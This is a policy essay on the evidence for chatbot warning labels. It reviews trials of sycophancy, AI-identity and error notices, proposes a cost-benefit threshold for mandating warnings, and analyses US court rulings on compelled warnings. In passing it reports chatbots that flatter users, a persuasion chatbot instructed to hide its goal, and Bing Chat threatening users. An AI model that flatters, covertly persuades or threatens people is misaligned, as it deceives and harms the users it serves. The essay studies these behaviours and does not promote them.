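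The trial is good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence that the labels had no influence on judgment. Before it began, the researchers decided to treat a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for both explicit labels extend to about 0.20, so neither label can be called ineffective by that standard. The strongest label lowered this belief by 0.09, close to the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity that counts as a success, though chance could more easily explain the smaller drop. The evidence of little or no effect is clearer for willingness to repair, which the strongest label barely changed.

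The trial also had no group that used a chatbot without the flattery, so it can't show how much harm a label would have had to undo. It measured what people said they should do about the conflict, not whether anyone apologized.

### Telling users something they do not know

The identity label may have failed because users already knew they were talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this in the week before a European Union rule took effect requiring that users know when they are dealing with an AI system. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot built to change their minds. One group saw no label. A second saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would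 argue for and its orders to hide that goal.

The chat moved people 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without a label, and 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers had set a range of 3.7 points either way as too small to matter. The difference fell within that range, which is stronger evidence of no effect than a result that merely fails to reach significance. Poor label design can't explain the result, since 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it afterward. But 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

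The card that disclosed the chatbot's purpose cut the shift by about half, to 6.3 points. This is one of the largest benefits that any trial of an AI disclosure has found, and the card worked on all 60 policy issues. People who saw it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not leave early, and if anything they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label.

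The card has limits as a model for risk warnings. It reduced persuasion whether or not the chatbot's arguments were good, and the trial did not test whether people became better at telling sound arguments from weak ones. The card also described the instructions for one particular chat, which a company could copy from its own files but a dishonest one could falsify. Disclosing something new does not always work, either. The sycophancy labels also told users something they might not have known, but hardly changed their judgment. Users may find it easier to resist a campaign with an agenda than a chatbot that flatters and agrees with them.

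### Notices that AI can make mistakes

The most common warning on AI products concerns accuracy, and like the identity label, it tells most people something they already believe. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that 70% thought AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did. Asked to highlight helpful and unhelpful phrases, people rated "AI can make mistakes" poorly and "Verify the results" well, with about four marking the latter as helpful for every one who did not. Several of the researchers work at Google, which has an interest in friendlier notices, and people may not follow a notice they like. Still, the preference makes sense, because "Verify the results" gives the reader something to do.

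Trials of whether such notices change decisions have had mixed results. The clearest benefit came in an early trial, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which showed 419 people 18 chatbot answers, split equally among accurate, slightly false and badly false. Half the participants also saw a notice that the answers "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the rated accuracy of badly false answers from 2.56 to 2.30 and of slightly false ones from 3.29 to 3.13. Ratings of accurate answers stayed at about 4, so the notice raised suspicion only of false answers, as a good warning should. But people who saw the notice were as willing as the others to "like" and share the false answers. Participants were also asked to rate accuracy, which ordinary users seldom stop to do.

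Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions. Their 400 participants answered difficult questions, saw a chatbot's advice and then answered again. Half the advice was wrong. In one condition every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." The researchers calculated a ratio for each group:

appropriate reliance = share who took good advice / share who took bad advice

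A ratio of 1 means that people followed the chatbot equally often whether it was right or wrong. On logic questions from the law school admission test, people without the reminder followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of 1.17. With the reminder, they followed 71% of the good and 44% of the bad, a ratio of 1.62. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on a task that involved guessing the number of beans in a jar, nor did it significantly raise people's final scores on the logic questions. The improvement in the ratio on the logic questions is promising but needs repeating, because it was barely statistically significant and the trial made many comparisons.

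A similar notice had little effect on medical students' diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT supported the other. Half the students saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it.

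That study's title is too strong. So few students changed their minds that the confidence interval on the odds ratio for changing runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds or more than doubled them. The students were also wary already, giving the chatbot's advice about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to make them warier. The researchers wrote the cases to be ambiguous, so a student who changed diagnosis had not necessarily made a mistake. The trial shows that the notice did little to skeptical students, but it can't show what the notice would do for a patient who trusts the chatbot.

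Specific warnings have not always worked better. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which some writers saw disclaimers that AI tends to distort opinions, for instance by making political views seem more extreme. Writers who saw no such disclaimer edited the AI's text 23.1% of the time, and none of the disclaimers reliably changed that rate. The writers seem to have accepted the distortion in exchange for clearer prose.

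A warning could also backfire if it makes a chatbot seem honest and therefore more reliable. Todkar (2026) argues this in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey of 52 people who gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

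Todkar's data do not support the claim of overconfidence, because the survey did not test whether people were right and so could not compare their confidence with their accuracy. The claim is based on written comments, including one from a respondent who thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The measure of influence is also unreliable. On average, respondents rated the influence of disclaimers at 3.12 out of 5 when they saw none and 3.40 when they saw the bold one, and the placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference. Most respondents were highly educated men, and they were reading paragraphs, not talking to a chatbot. Todkar calls the study exploratory. The backfire effect is worth testing properly, because requiring a disclaimer that backfires would add to the harm.

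Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this literature and concluded that general warnings about errors have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods researchers have tried. More specific help did better. In one experiment, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the system cited sources, probably because citations made checking easier. But explaining the answer made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

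The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which trials tend to merge. A user can doubt an answer and still use it because checking would take ten minutes. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so when a notice failed, researchers could not tell whether people had missed it, disbelieved it or been too busy to act. That makes it hard to know what to change in the next version.

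### What the trials leave untested

Most of these trials ran on researchers' own pages, often with answers written in advance, and people took part for pay. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies of real organizations' chatbots were rare. A person with a real problem may read a warning more carefully than a paid participant, or may be too upset to read it.

The trials were also short. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and Ibrahim and colleagues' had a single conversation. Someone who uses a companion chatbot every night will see its notices hundreds of times, including the periodic reminders that some states require. Both Bo's group and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the benefits they found to fade with repetition. A comment collected by Kelley and colleagues hints at this: one user checked the AI's answers at first but stopped after coming to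 trust it. If people do get used to the notices, the positive results above are an upper limit on what the same notices would achieve in daily use. A notice that had no effect in the first ten minutes is unlikely to have one later, though a reminder at a particular moment, such as the third hour of a conversation, might.

None of the trials tested minors as a group, although most of the legislation aims to protect them. A 13-year-old may understand less of a warning than an adult does, or may take it as a dare, and the evidence on adults cannot show which.

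The trials did not measure actual harm either, because detecting effects on rare outcomes takes far more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. For a *d* of 0.15, that is about 700, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited for each label. For a *d* of 0.05, it is 6,400. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, and a warning prevents a fifth of those cases, a trial would need about 3.5 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Only the largest AI companies have that many users. Everyone else will have to measure earlier steps, such as whether users end a session sooner or call a crisis line, and then estimate the effect on harm.

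## How sure should a regulator be before requiring a warning?

Regulators will rarely have a trial large enough to show how much serious harm a warning prevents, so they have to work from estimates. How confident they should be that a product is dangerous before requiring a warning depends on how much harm the warning would prevent if it is, and on the warning's drawbacks whether or not it is. A simple rule that compares expected losses shows how these factors combine. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

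### A threshold for warning

Let *p* be the probability that the product causes the harm, *L* the amount of harm each year if it does, and *e* the share of that harm the warning prevents. Let *c* be the yearly loss caused by the warning, meaning the benefits lost by people it deters and the attention it takes from other warnings.

Without a warning, the expected harm is *pL*. With one, it falls to *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, but the regulator also incurs *c*, because the warning deters people whether or not the product is dangerous. Warning is therefore better when

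*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

and the threshold, the lowest probability that justifies a warning, is

*p*\* = *c* / (*e* × *L*)

The probability *p* measures confidence that a product causes harm, while *L* accounts for how often the harm occurs. For a product that harms one user in 10,000, *p* could still be 95% if researchers were nearly certain that the product caused those cases.

Suppose that a product, if dangerous, seriously harms 100 of every million users a year, and that a warning would prevent 10% of those cases. The warning would also put off 20,000 people who would have benefited. If the regulator judges that 5,000 such losses are as bad as one serious harm, *c* is 4 and the threshold is 4/10, or 40%. The warning would prevent five serious harms on average if the probability of danger is 50%, but only three if it is 30%, while the lost benefits are equivalent to four serious harms in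 both cases.

| Serious harms a year per million users, if the product is dangerous (*L*) | Share the warning prevents (*e*) | Cost of the warning (*c*) | Threshold (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 5% | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 2% | 4 | Over 100%, so never warn |

If *L* is 100 and the warning prevents less than 4% of the harm, no amount of evidence that the product is dangerous justifies the warning. Even if the product is certainly dangerous, the warning prevents fewer than four harms and imposes a burden equivalent to four. A legislature in that position would do better to test other wordings than to hear more testimony about victims. This could easily be true of AI products, since the labels that researchers have tried on flattering chatbots barely changed users' judgment.

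The rule also fits FDA's practice of requiring more evidence for a contraindication than for an ordinary warning, since a mistaken contraindication does patients more harm. The threshold for aspirin was low because parents lost little by giving it up.

In practice, a regulator has a range of estimates for each quantity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which concerns evidence that an AI system is fit for a particular use, recommends asking whether the same action remains justified under each credible possibility. Suppose *L* is between 100 and 1,000, *e* is between 2% and 10%, *c* is 4, and the regulator puts *p* at 60%. The warning is worthwhile in three of the four combinations of extreme values. The exception is when the harm is rare and the warning is weak, so the regulator knows to investigate whether that is the case.

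### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, which can hide large differences between users. Suppose 100,000 of the million users are vulnerable and suffer 90 of the 100 serious harms, while the burden of the warning falls evenly on everyone. For the vulnerable group, the warning prevents up to nine harms and imposes a burden equivalent to 0.4 harms, so the threshold is about 4%. For everyone else, it prevents at most one harm and imposes a burden equivalent to 3.6, so no evidence could justify it. A warning shown only to the vulnerable group would be far better than one shown to all users.

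That group is hard to identify. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for the state legislature, reports that age and attachment style affect how readily people form intimate relationships with chatbots. A company can't learn a user's attachment style from a sign-up form, but it can see when someone has been talking for five hours, and the study cites research suggesting that long conversations make harm more likely.

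If companies redesign a product to avoid a warning, *e* should also include the harm this prevents, which may be much larger than the effect on readers. Proposition 65 has worked partly by prompting such redesigns. California's suitability sentence can't prompt them, but an approach JCOTS suggests for chatbot rules in general could. States could exempt products whose makers demonstrate safeguards in a risk assessment, or products that limit risky features, for instance by stopping users from chatting for more than three hours continuously. Adding such an exemption to a warning requirement would give companies a reason to design safer products.

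Some people would defend a warning that changed nobody's behavior by arguing that users have a right to know. The rule gives such a warning no value. A regulator who accepts the right could add a term, *r*, for the value of being informed about a real hazard, which makes the threshold *c* / (*eL* + *r*). With *L* at 100, *e* at 2%, *c* at 4 and *r* at 3, the threshold falls from 200%, which no evidence could meet, to 80%. But a large enough *r* would justify almost any warning, so the regulator should have to defend its choice of *r*. The right to know also supports only warnings that inform people.

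Reversibility also complicates the comparison. People wrongly scared away from a chatbot by a warning can usually come back, but a suicide cannot be reversed. This favors warning early, though less than it seems to, because regulators seldom withdraw warnings, and people who have stopped using a product may never hear that its warning was withdrawn.

### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

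In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* from a group of scholars. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence should include harm that has already happened as well as modeling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

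The threshold rule supports them on this point, because a simulation that raises *p* from 5% to 15% counts for as much as a cohort study that does the same. The dispute is over how far a given simulation should move the estimate, and AI policy has no settled way to resolve it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found no established process for forming a scientific consensus and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, create one. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which ties its terms for uncertainty to numerical likelihoods and records dissent. A regulator applying a threshold could use a body like that to get a probability that comes from neither the companies nor their critics.

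The California report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared. A warning is ineffective if *e* is low, and an unnecessary warning comes from overestimating *p*. A legislature can test the warning to reduce the first risk while studying the product to reduce the second.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more suspicious of demands for evidence. They argue that the existing evidence understates some risks, because companies control much of it and researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A regulator who has seen little evidence of harm should therefore ask whether anyone has looked.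 If nobody has, the lack of evidence is no reason to lower or raise *p*.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which are cheaper and produce information. By this reasoning, a regulator needs almost no proof of harm before adopting a rule that costs very little.

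Risk warnings don't fit this scheme well. They look like nutrition labels, but they contain a conclusion about the product, and the antidepressant warning probably led to patients receiving considerably less care. None of the 15 regulatory goals that Casper and colleagues list is a risk warning. Most would require developers to register, assess, document or report something, as frontier transparency laws do, and the only label identifies content as AI-generated. Their argument strongly supports making companies collect and publish data, but gives much weaker support for warning users.

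Opponents of early regulation want more proof before governments do anything new. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wrote that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Marginal risk is a sound concept, and Bommasani and colleagues also recommend using it. If a teenager would have found the same dangerous advice on a web forum, *L* should not include that harm. But waiting until the marginal risk is understood means demanding a high *p* whatever the stakes. That is reasonable when a burdensome rule would address a modest harm, but not when a rule that imposes little burden would address a grave one.

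A different objection is that nobody can know *p*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory from which to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled general forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government imposing burdens on people must be able to justify its probabilities to them.

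Imprecise estimates matter only when they fall on both sides of the threshold. Both medians would support the same decision if the threshold for some measure were 40%, but they would support opposite decisions if it were 1%, and the regulator would then have no good way to choose between them. Chatbot harms are also much easier to study than extinction, because researchers can follow users and compare them with non-users. And a regulator who declines to estimate *p* and does nothing is acting as if *p* were below the threshold.

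Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification still applies to risk warnings, because a regulator can't justify a made-up figure by putting it in a formula.

Warnings to users also fail against the most catastrophic risks because users cannot protect themselves by heeding them. Bommasani and colleagues note that seat belts let people reduce their own risk, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, a banner shown to other users protects nobody. Because *e* is close to zero, even a very large *L* may not justify the banner, although it may justify other measures.

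### The tobacco analogy

Casper and colleagues fear that "evidence-based policy" will become an excuse for delay, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. In both cases, companies emphasized uncertainty in public while their own research pointed to harm. ExxonMobil's scientists modeled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, according to the California report, while the company called climate projections speculative.

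The tobacco case is the closer comparison because it involved a warning. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52% higher among smokers. In 1965, even after the Surgeon General's report, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence." US cigarette packs first carried a warning in 1966.

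A rough calculation shows why that position was mistaken. If 1% of comparable nonsmokers died each year, a 52% higher rate would mean 5,200 additional deaths a year per million smokers. A warning that prevented only 1% of those deaths would have saved 52 people a year. Even if the warning's burdens had been as bad as ten deaths a year, a regulator would have needed to be only about 19% sure that smoking caused the additional deaths, and the evidence of 1954 surely justified more confidence than that. By this calculation, the warning came at least a decade late.

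Chatbots differ from cigarettes in ways that raise the threshold of evidence for requiring a warning. Smokers who quit gave up a pleasure, but a lonely person who avoids a chatbot may give up real help. Nobody has measured the harm from chatbots as researchers had measured deaths from smoking by 1954. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. The analogy also has the same hindsight problem as studies of late drug warnings, because it relies on an alarm that proved right.

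Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research. This counts against the idea that companies control the evidence reaching regulators by submitting large numbers of studies. But earlier research cited in the paper found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Counting citations also can't detect research that a company withheld, which was central to the tobacco scandal.

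The tobacco case also shows that a weak warning can block a stronger one. Companies lobbied for the single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The weaker federal rules then overrode state efforts. If a mild warning displaces a better one, that loss is part of *c*.

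### Warnings with a review date

The threshold rule treats the decision as final, but a regulator can require a warning, learn from its effects, and then revise or withdraw it. The chance to learn can justify a warning that would not be justified as a permanent measure.

Suppose the hazard is certain, *L* is 100 and *c* is 4, but nobody knows how well the warning works. There is a 20% chance that it prevents 10% of the harm and an 80% chance that it prevents only 2%. On average it prevents 3.6 serious harms a year, which is less than *c*, so a regulator who could never revisit the decision should not require it. Now suppose one year of data would show which is true. The expected net loss in the trial year is 0.4. Afterward the regulator drops the warning if it works badly and keeps it if it works well, for a net gain equivalent to preventing six serious harms a year. The expected gain is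 therefore 1.2 in every later year, which more than offsets the trial year's loss by the end of the second year. Showing the warning to only half the users at first would halve the initial loss and provide a comparison group.

A provisional warning works only if someone collects the data, so it needs a duty to study the product and the warning, along with a date on which the regulator must review the results. The FDA came close to this when it ordered a trial along with varenicline's boxed warning. US pesticide law similarly lets regulators approve a product conditionally and re-evaluate it as the science develops.

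Companies are unlikely to collect the data voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice telling businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help an opposing lawyer sway a jury. A company that follows this advice has good reason not to investigate, unless the law requires it to and penalizes it if it doesn't.

JCOTS proposed something similar for Virginia in August 2026. It found little evidence of a causal link between chatbots' design and emotional harm across the population, but concluded that "the observable risks warrant legislative action." It drew partly on the history of social media, where products changed faster than researchers could study them and companies kept the most useful data to themselves. It also cited evidence given to the British government that individual cases of documented harm have historically been enough to force changes to other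 unsafe products.

That precedent helps show that a harm is possible, but the decision to warn also depends on how common the harm is, which individual cases don't show. Acting on such cases is easiest to justify when the action imposes little burden, as many of the commission's options would. The commission suggests that operators file risk assessments with the state's behavioral health department, report adverse incidents, and submit yearly summaries of users' complaints. Community mental health agencies would record crises associated with digital harms. After a year, JCOTS would report on the quality of the data and recommend improvements.

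These proposals would improve the evidence on hazards more than the evidence on warnings. JCOTS also suggests a permanent notice that the chatbot is not human and a reminder to take a break every two hours, but it doesn't propose comparing users who see them with users who don't. Calculating an incident rate would require the number of users and their hours of use as well as the incident reports. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law, so it is unclear who would check the companies' figures.

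JCOTS doesn't suggest that any requirement should lapse if the data fail to support it. Without such a provision, a useless warning can stay in place even after a careful review. But if every warning expired on a fixed date, companies would gain by delaying their studies until then. It would be better to let a warning expire only if the companies have delivered adequate data, and to extend it automatically if they haven't. Small companies may be unable to afford the research, as droperidol's manufacturer was, so several could share one study or the state could pay for it.

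The regulator should also decide before the study begins which results would lead it to keep, change or drop the warning. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends setting evidence standards before testing where feasible. In a one-year study, the regulator would have to rely on early results, such as whether users who see the warning take more breaks. If it chose the measures afterward, both sides could pick the ones that suited them, as they still do in the debate over antidepressant warnings.

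## What must a US government prove in court to compel a warning?

The government could show that a warning would prevent far more harm than it causes and still lose in court, because the First Amendment protects a company's freedom to stay silent as well as its freedom to speak. A company can ask a judge to block a mandated warning, and what the government must prove depends on which of three levels of review the judge applies.

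### The three levels of review

The Zauderer test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer, Philip Zauderer, because his ad said clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Zauderer's case was about misleading advertising, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) cites several federal appeals courts that apply the test to other commercial disclosures.

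Courts can reject a required warning as too burdensome even if it is true. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a 29-word notice that California required in some pregnancy centers' advertisements, in as many as 13 languages in Los Angeles County. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have filled a fifth of every soda advertisement.

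Intermediate scrutiny applies to most other rules on commercial speech, defined most narrowly as speech that only proposes a sale. The government must show that its interest is substantial, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court added that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it.

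Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government compels noncommercial speech. They rarely uphold laws under this standard, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

| Level of review | What it covers | Hazard evidence | Warning-effect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zauderer test | Factual, uncontroversial statements about what a business sells | Enough to put the statement's truth beyond good-faith dispute | A reasonable connection to the state's aim |
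| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | Proof that the harm is real | Proof that the warning will materially reduce it |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | Proof of a compelling problem | Proof that no less restrictive measure would serve |

Under the Zauderer test, a government needs little evidence that a warning works but strong evidence that it is true. A regulator who compared expected losses would often do the reverse, accepting real doubt about a grave hazard but requiring some evidence that the warning changes behavior.

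### When scientists disagree

Courts often decide whether a warning gets the lenient test by asking if it is "uncontroversial." The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considers a statement uncontroversial if its truth is not "subject to good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute" and it is not an integral part of a live, contentious political or moral debate. In three recent rulings, much depended on the state of the science.

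*National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2023, concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, which led California to list it under Proposition 65 and require warnings. The international agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, not whether it does at the doses people usually encounter. The US Environmental Protection Agency and regulators in several other countries had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. California's standard warning would have described it as "known" to the state to cause cancer.

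During the lawsuit, California offered softer wording, including a version that reported both the international agency's conclusion and the American regulator's. The court rejected that version too, by two votes to one, because its overall message was still that glyphosate is dangerous. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled against the state, partly because California could publicize its view itself. In May 2025 another federal judge permanently blocked Proposition 65 cancer warnings for acrylamide in food, and in November 2025 a federal judge in Colorado quoted the glyphosate ruling as authority.

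The pornography case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), concerned a Texas law that required sites to display several health warnings, including that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development" and that it increases the demand for prostitution and child exploitation. Texas relied on studies linking pornography to these harms, while the sites' expert, a neuroscientist, disputed the claims. The Fifth Circuit treated the sites' landing pages as commercial speech but found the statements too contested for the Zauderer test. The warnings also failed intermediate scrutiny, so they stayed blocked. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the same law's age checks, but the warnings were not before it.

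Two weeks after the pornography ruling, the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's graphic cigarette warnings in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). The FDA had paired each of 11 statements, such as "Smoking causes head and neck cancer," with a realistic picture that would cover the top half of the pack. The companies objected mostly to the pictures, which they called provocative. The court held that an accurate picture of a disease is factual even if it upsets people, and that a company's dislike of a statement doesn't make the statement controversial.

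The FDA did not have to prove that fewer people would smoke. It defended the warnings as a way to improve public understanding, and it had consumer studies of whether people learned something new from them. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, applied intermediate scrutiny to an earlier set of pictures and struck them down, because the agency's stated aim was to reduce smoking but it estimated they would cut the smoking rate by only 0.088%. The evidence of hazard was overwhelming both times, but the level of review and the purpose the agency had to support were different.

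The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024. Two months later a Texas trial judge blocked the pictures again for a reason unrelated to free speech, finding that Congress had specified nine warnings but the FDA had issued 11.

These rulings are in tension with drug law, which requires a warning on reasonable evidence of a causal association, long before scientists agree. Careful wording can satisfy both. The phrase "potential increased risk" on the GLP-1 labels, for example, can be accurate while researchers still disagree about the cause. But under the glyphosate ruling, careful wording won't always be enough.

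The definition of "uncontroversial" also rewards companies for prolonging a dispute. In 1982, for example, pediatricians asked for the aspirin label to be delayed, as an industry-funded group had urged. An aspirin maker could have told a judge that this request showed a good-faith scientific dispute. The FDA had strong evidence of the hazard and might still have won under intermediate scrutiny, but it would have had to show that the label would work. The words "good-faith" let judges disregard doubt that an industry has paid for, if they can recognize it.

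### The Colorado law

The court ruling closest to the AI debate concerns social media. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube, Reddit and X, sued to block part of a 2024 Colorado law before it took effect. The law required platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to give users under 18 information to help them understand social media's effects on the developing brain and on young people's health. The information had to be supported by peer-reviewed articles or by sources in a resource bank that the state would set up.

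A platform could either design its own notice, guided by standards from the state's chief information officer, or show a pop-up to minors who had spent an hour on the platform that day or were using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up had to repeat at least every 30 minutes. Fines ran up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer counted as a separate violation.

In *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, federal trial judge William Martínez (2025) found that NetChoice was likely to win and blocked the requirement on November 6. His main reason was that the notices were not commercial speech, so the Zauderer test did not apply. He wrote that they did more than propose a sale because they made companies "opine" on a matter of social, political and scientific concern.

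He confirmed this with three factors that courts use in close cases. The notices weren't advertisements, they concerned social media in general and not a particular product, and the companies had no economic motive to show them. On appeal, the Colorado Attorney General gave a good answer, arguing that this reasoning would make every product warning non-commercial, since no warning is an advertisement and no seller profits from one. A cigarette warning would fail at least two of the three factors. Only the remaining factor, whether the notice concerns a particular product, distinguishes the Colorado notices from most safety labels.

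Martínez also rejected the state's claim that a platform's whole relationship with its users is commercial. The Supreme Court has held that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. On that basis, he distinguished the pornography case, in which the Fifth Circuit had compared a site's landing page to the entrance of a strip club.

Under strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about excessive social media use. He didn't decide whether social media harms them. The state lost because it had less restrictive options. It could have offered companies incentives to show notices voluntarily, or told minors about the risks itself, as it was already starting to do with the resource bank.

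Colorado replied that lessons in school are no substitute for a notice at the moment of use. That is plausible, since a 14-year-old scrolling at 1 a.m. won't see a web page of scholarly articles. But Martínez noted that the state had offered no evidence for this claim, and he doubted that even a somewhat more effective message would justify the requirement. A government can nearly always publish its own message, so this reasoning would defeat almost any compelled warning that reaches strict scrutiny. A state's best reply would be an experiment showing that notices inside an app work much better than a public campaign.

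Under Colorado's law, the chief information officer's standards were supposed to draw on research of this kind, into the "efficacy of notifications." The state had not published the standards when Martínez ruled, eight weeks before the law was due to take effect. He thought they would make no difference, because they concerned the content and frequency of the notices, not whether companies had to speak at all.

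In *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional*, law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the mandate on policy as well as legal grounds. He expects minors to resent a pop-up every 30 minutes and then stop noticing it. He also argues that a message only about risks could lead them to cut back on use that benefits them. He cites no trials, but his prediction that minors will stop noticing the pop-up fits research on habituation.

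### The appeal and the Minnesota case

Colorado appealed the ruling to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in support. According to Curley (2026), in *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, they argued that protecting minors' mental health justified the law even under strict scrutiny. Colorado itself dropped that argument on appeal and relied on the Zauderer test.

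NetChoice compared the notices to government warnings on book jackets or before films, as MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026) reports. Groups with no stake in platforms' profits also opposed the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, and several other groups told the court that the required message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial," according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

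Colorado answered that a company can sell expression and still owe its customers a safety warning. If a newspaper were printed on paper that caught fire in sunlight, a warning about the paper would not affect its journalism. The state also pointed out that its law prescribed no text, so a company's notice could be equivocal if the research was. In any lawsuit, the attorney general would have to prove that peer-reviewed work didn't support the notice.

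To show how easy compliance would be, Colorado offered a sample notice for YouTube: "Time for a break? Research shows that sleep can improve mental and physical health." The notice is easy to defend because it doesn't mention social media and so avoids the claim that people disagree about. For the same reason, it is hard to see how it would help a teenager understand what social media does to the brain, as the law required.

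Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), an announcement from the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The foundation did not give his reason. The injunction therefore stays in place, and the Tenth Circuit won't decide whether such notices are commercial speech. Other courts can find the trial judge's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

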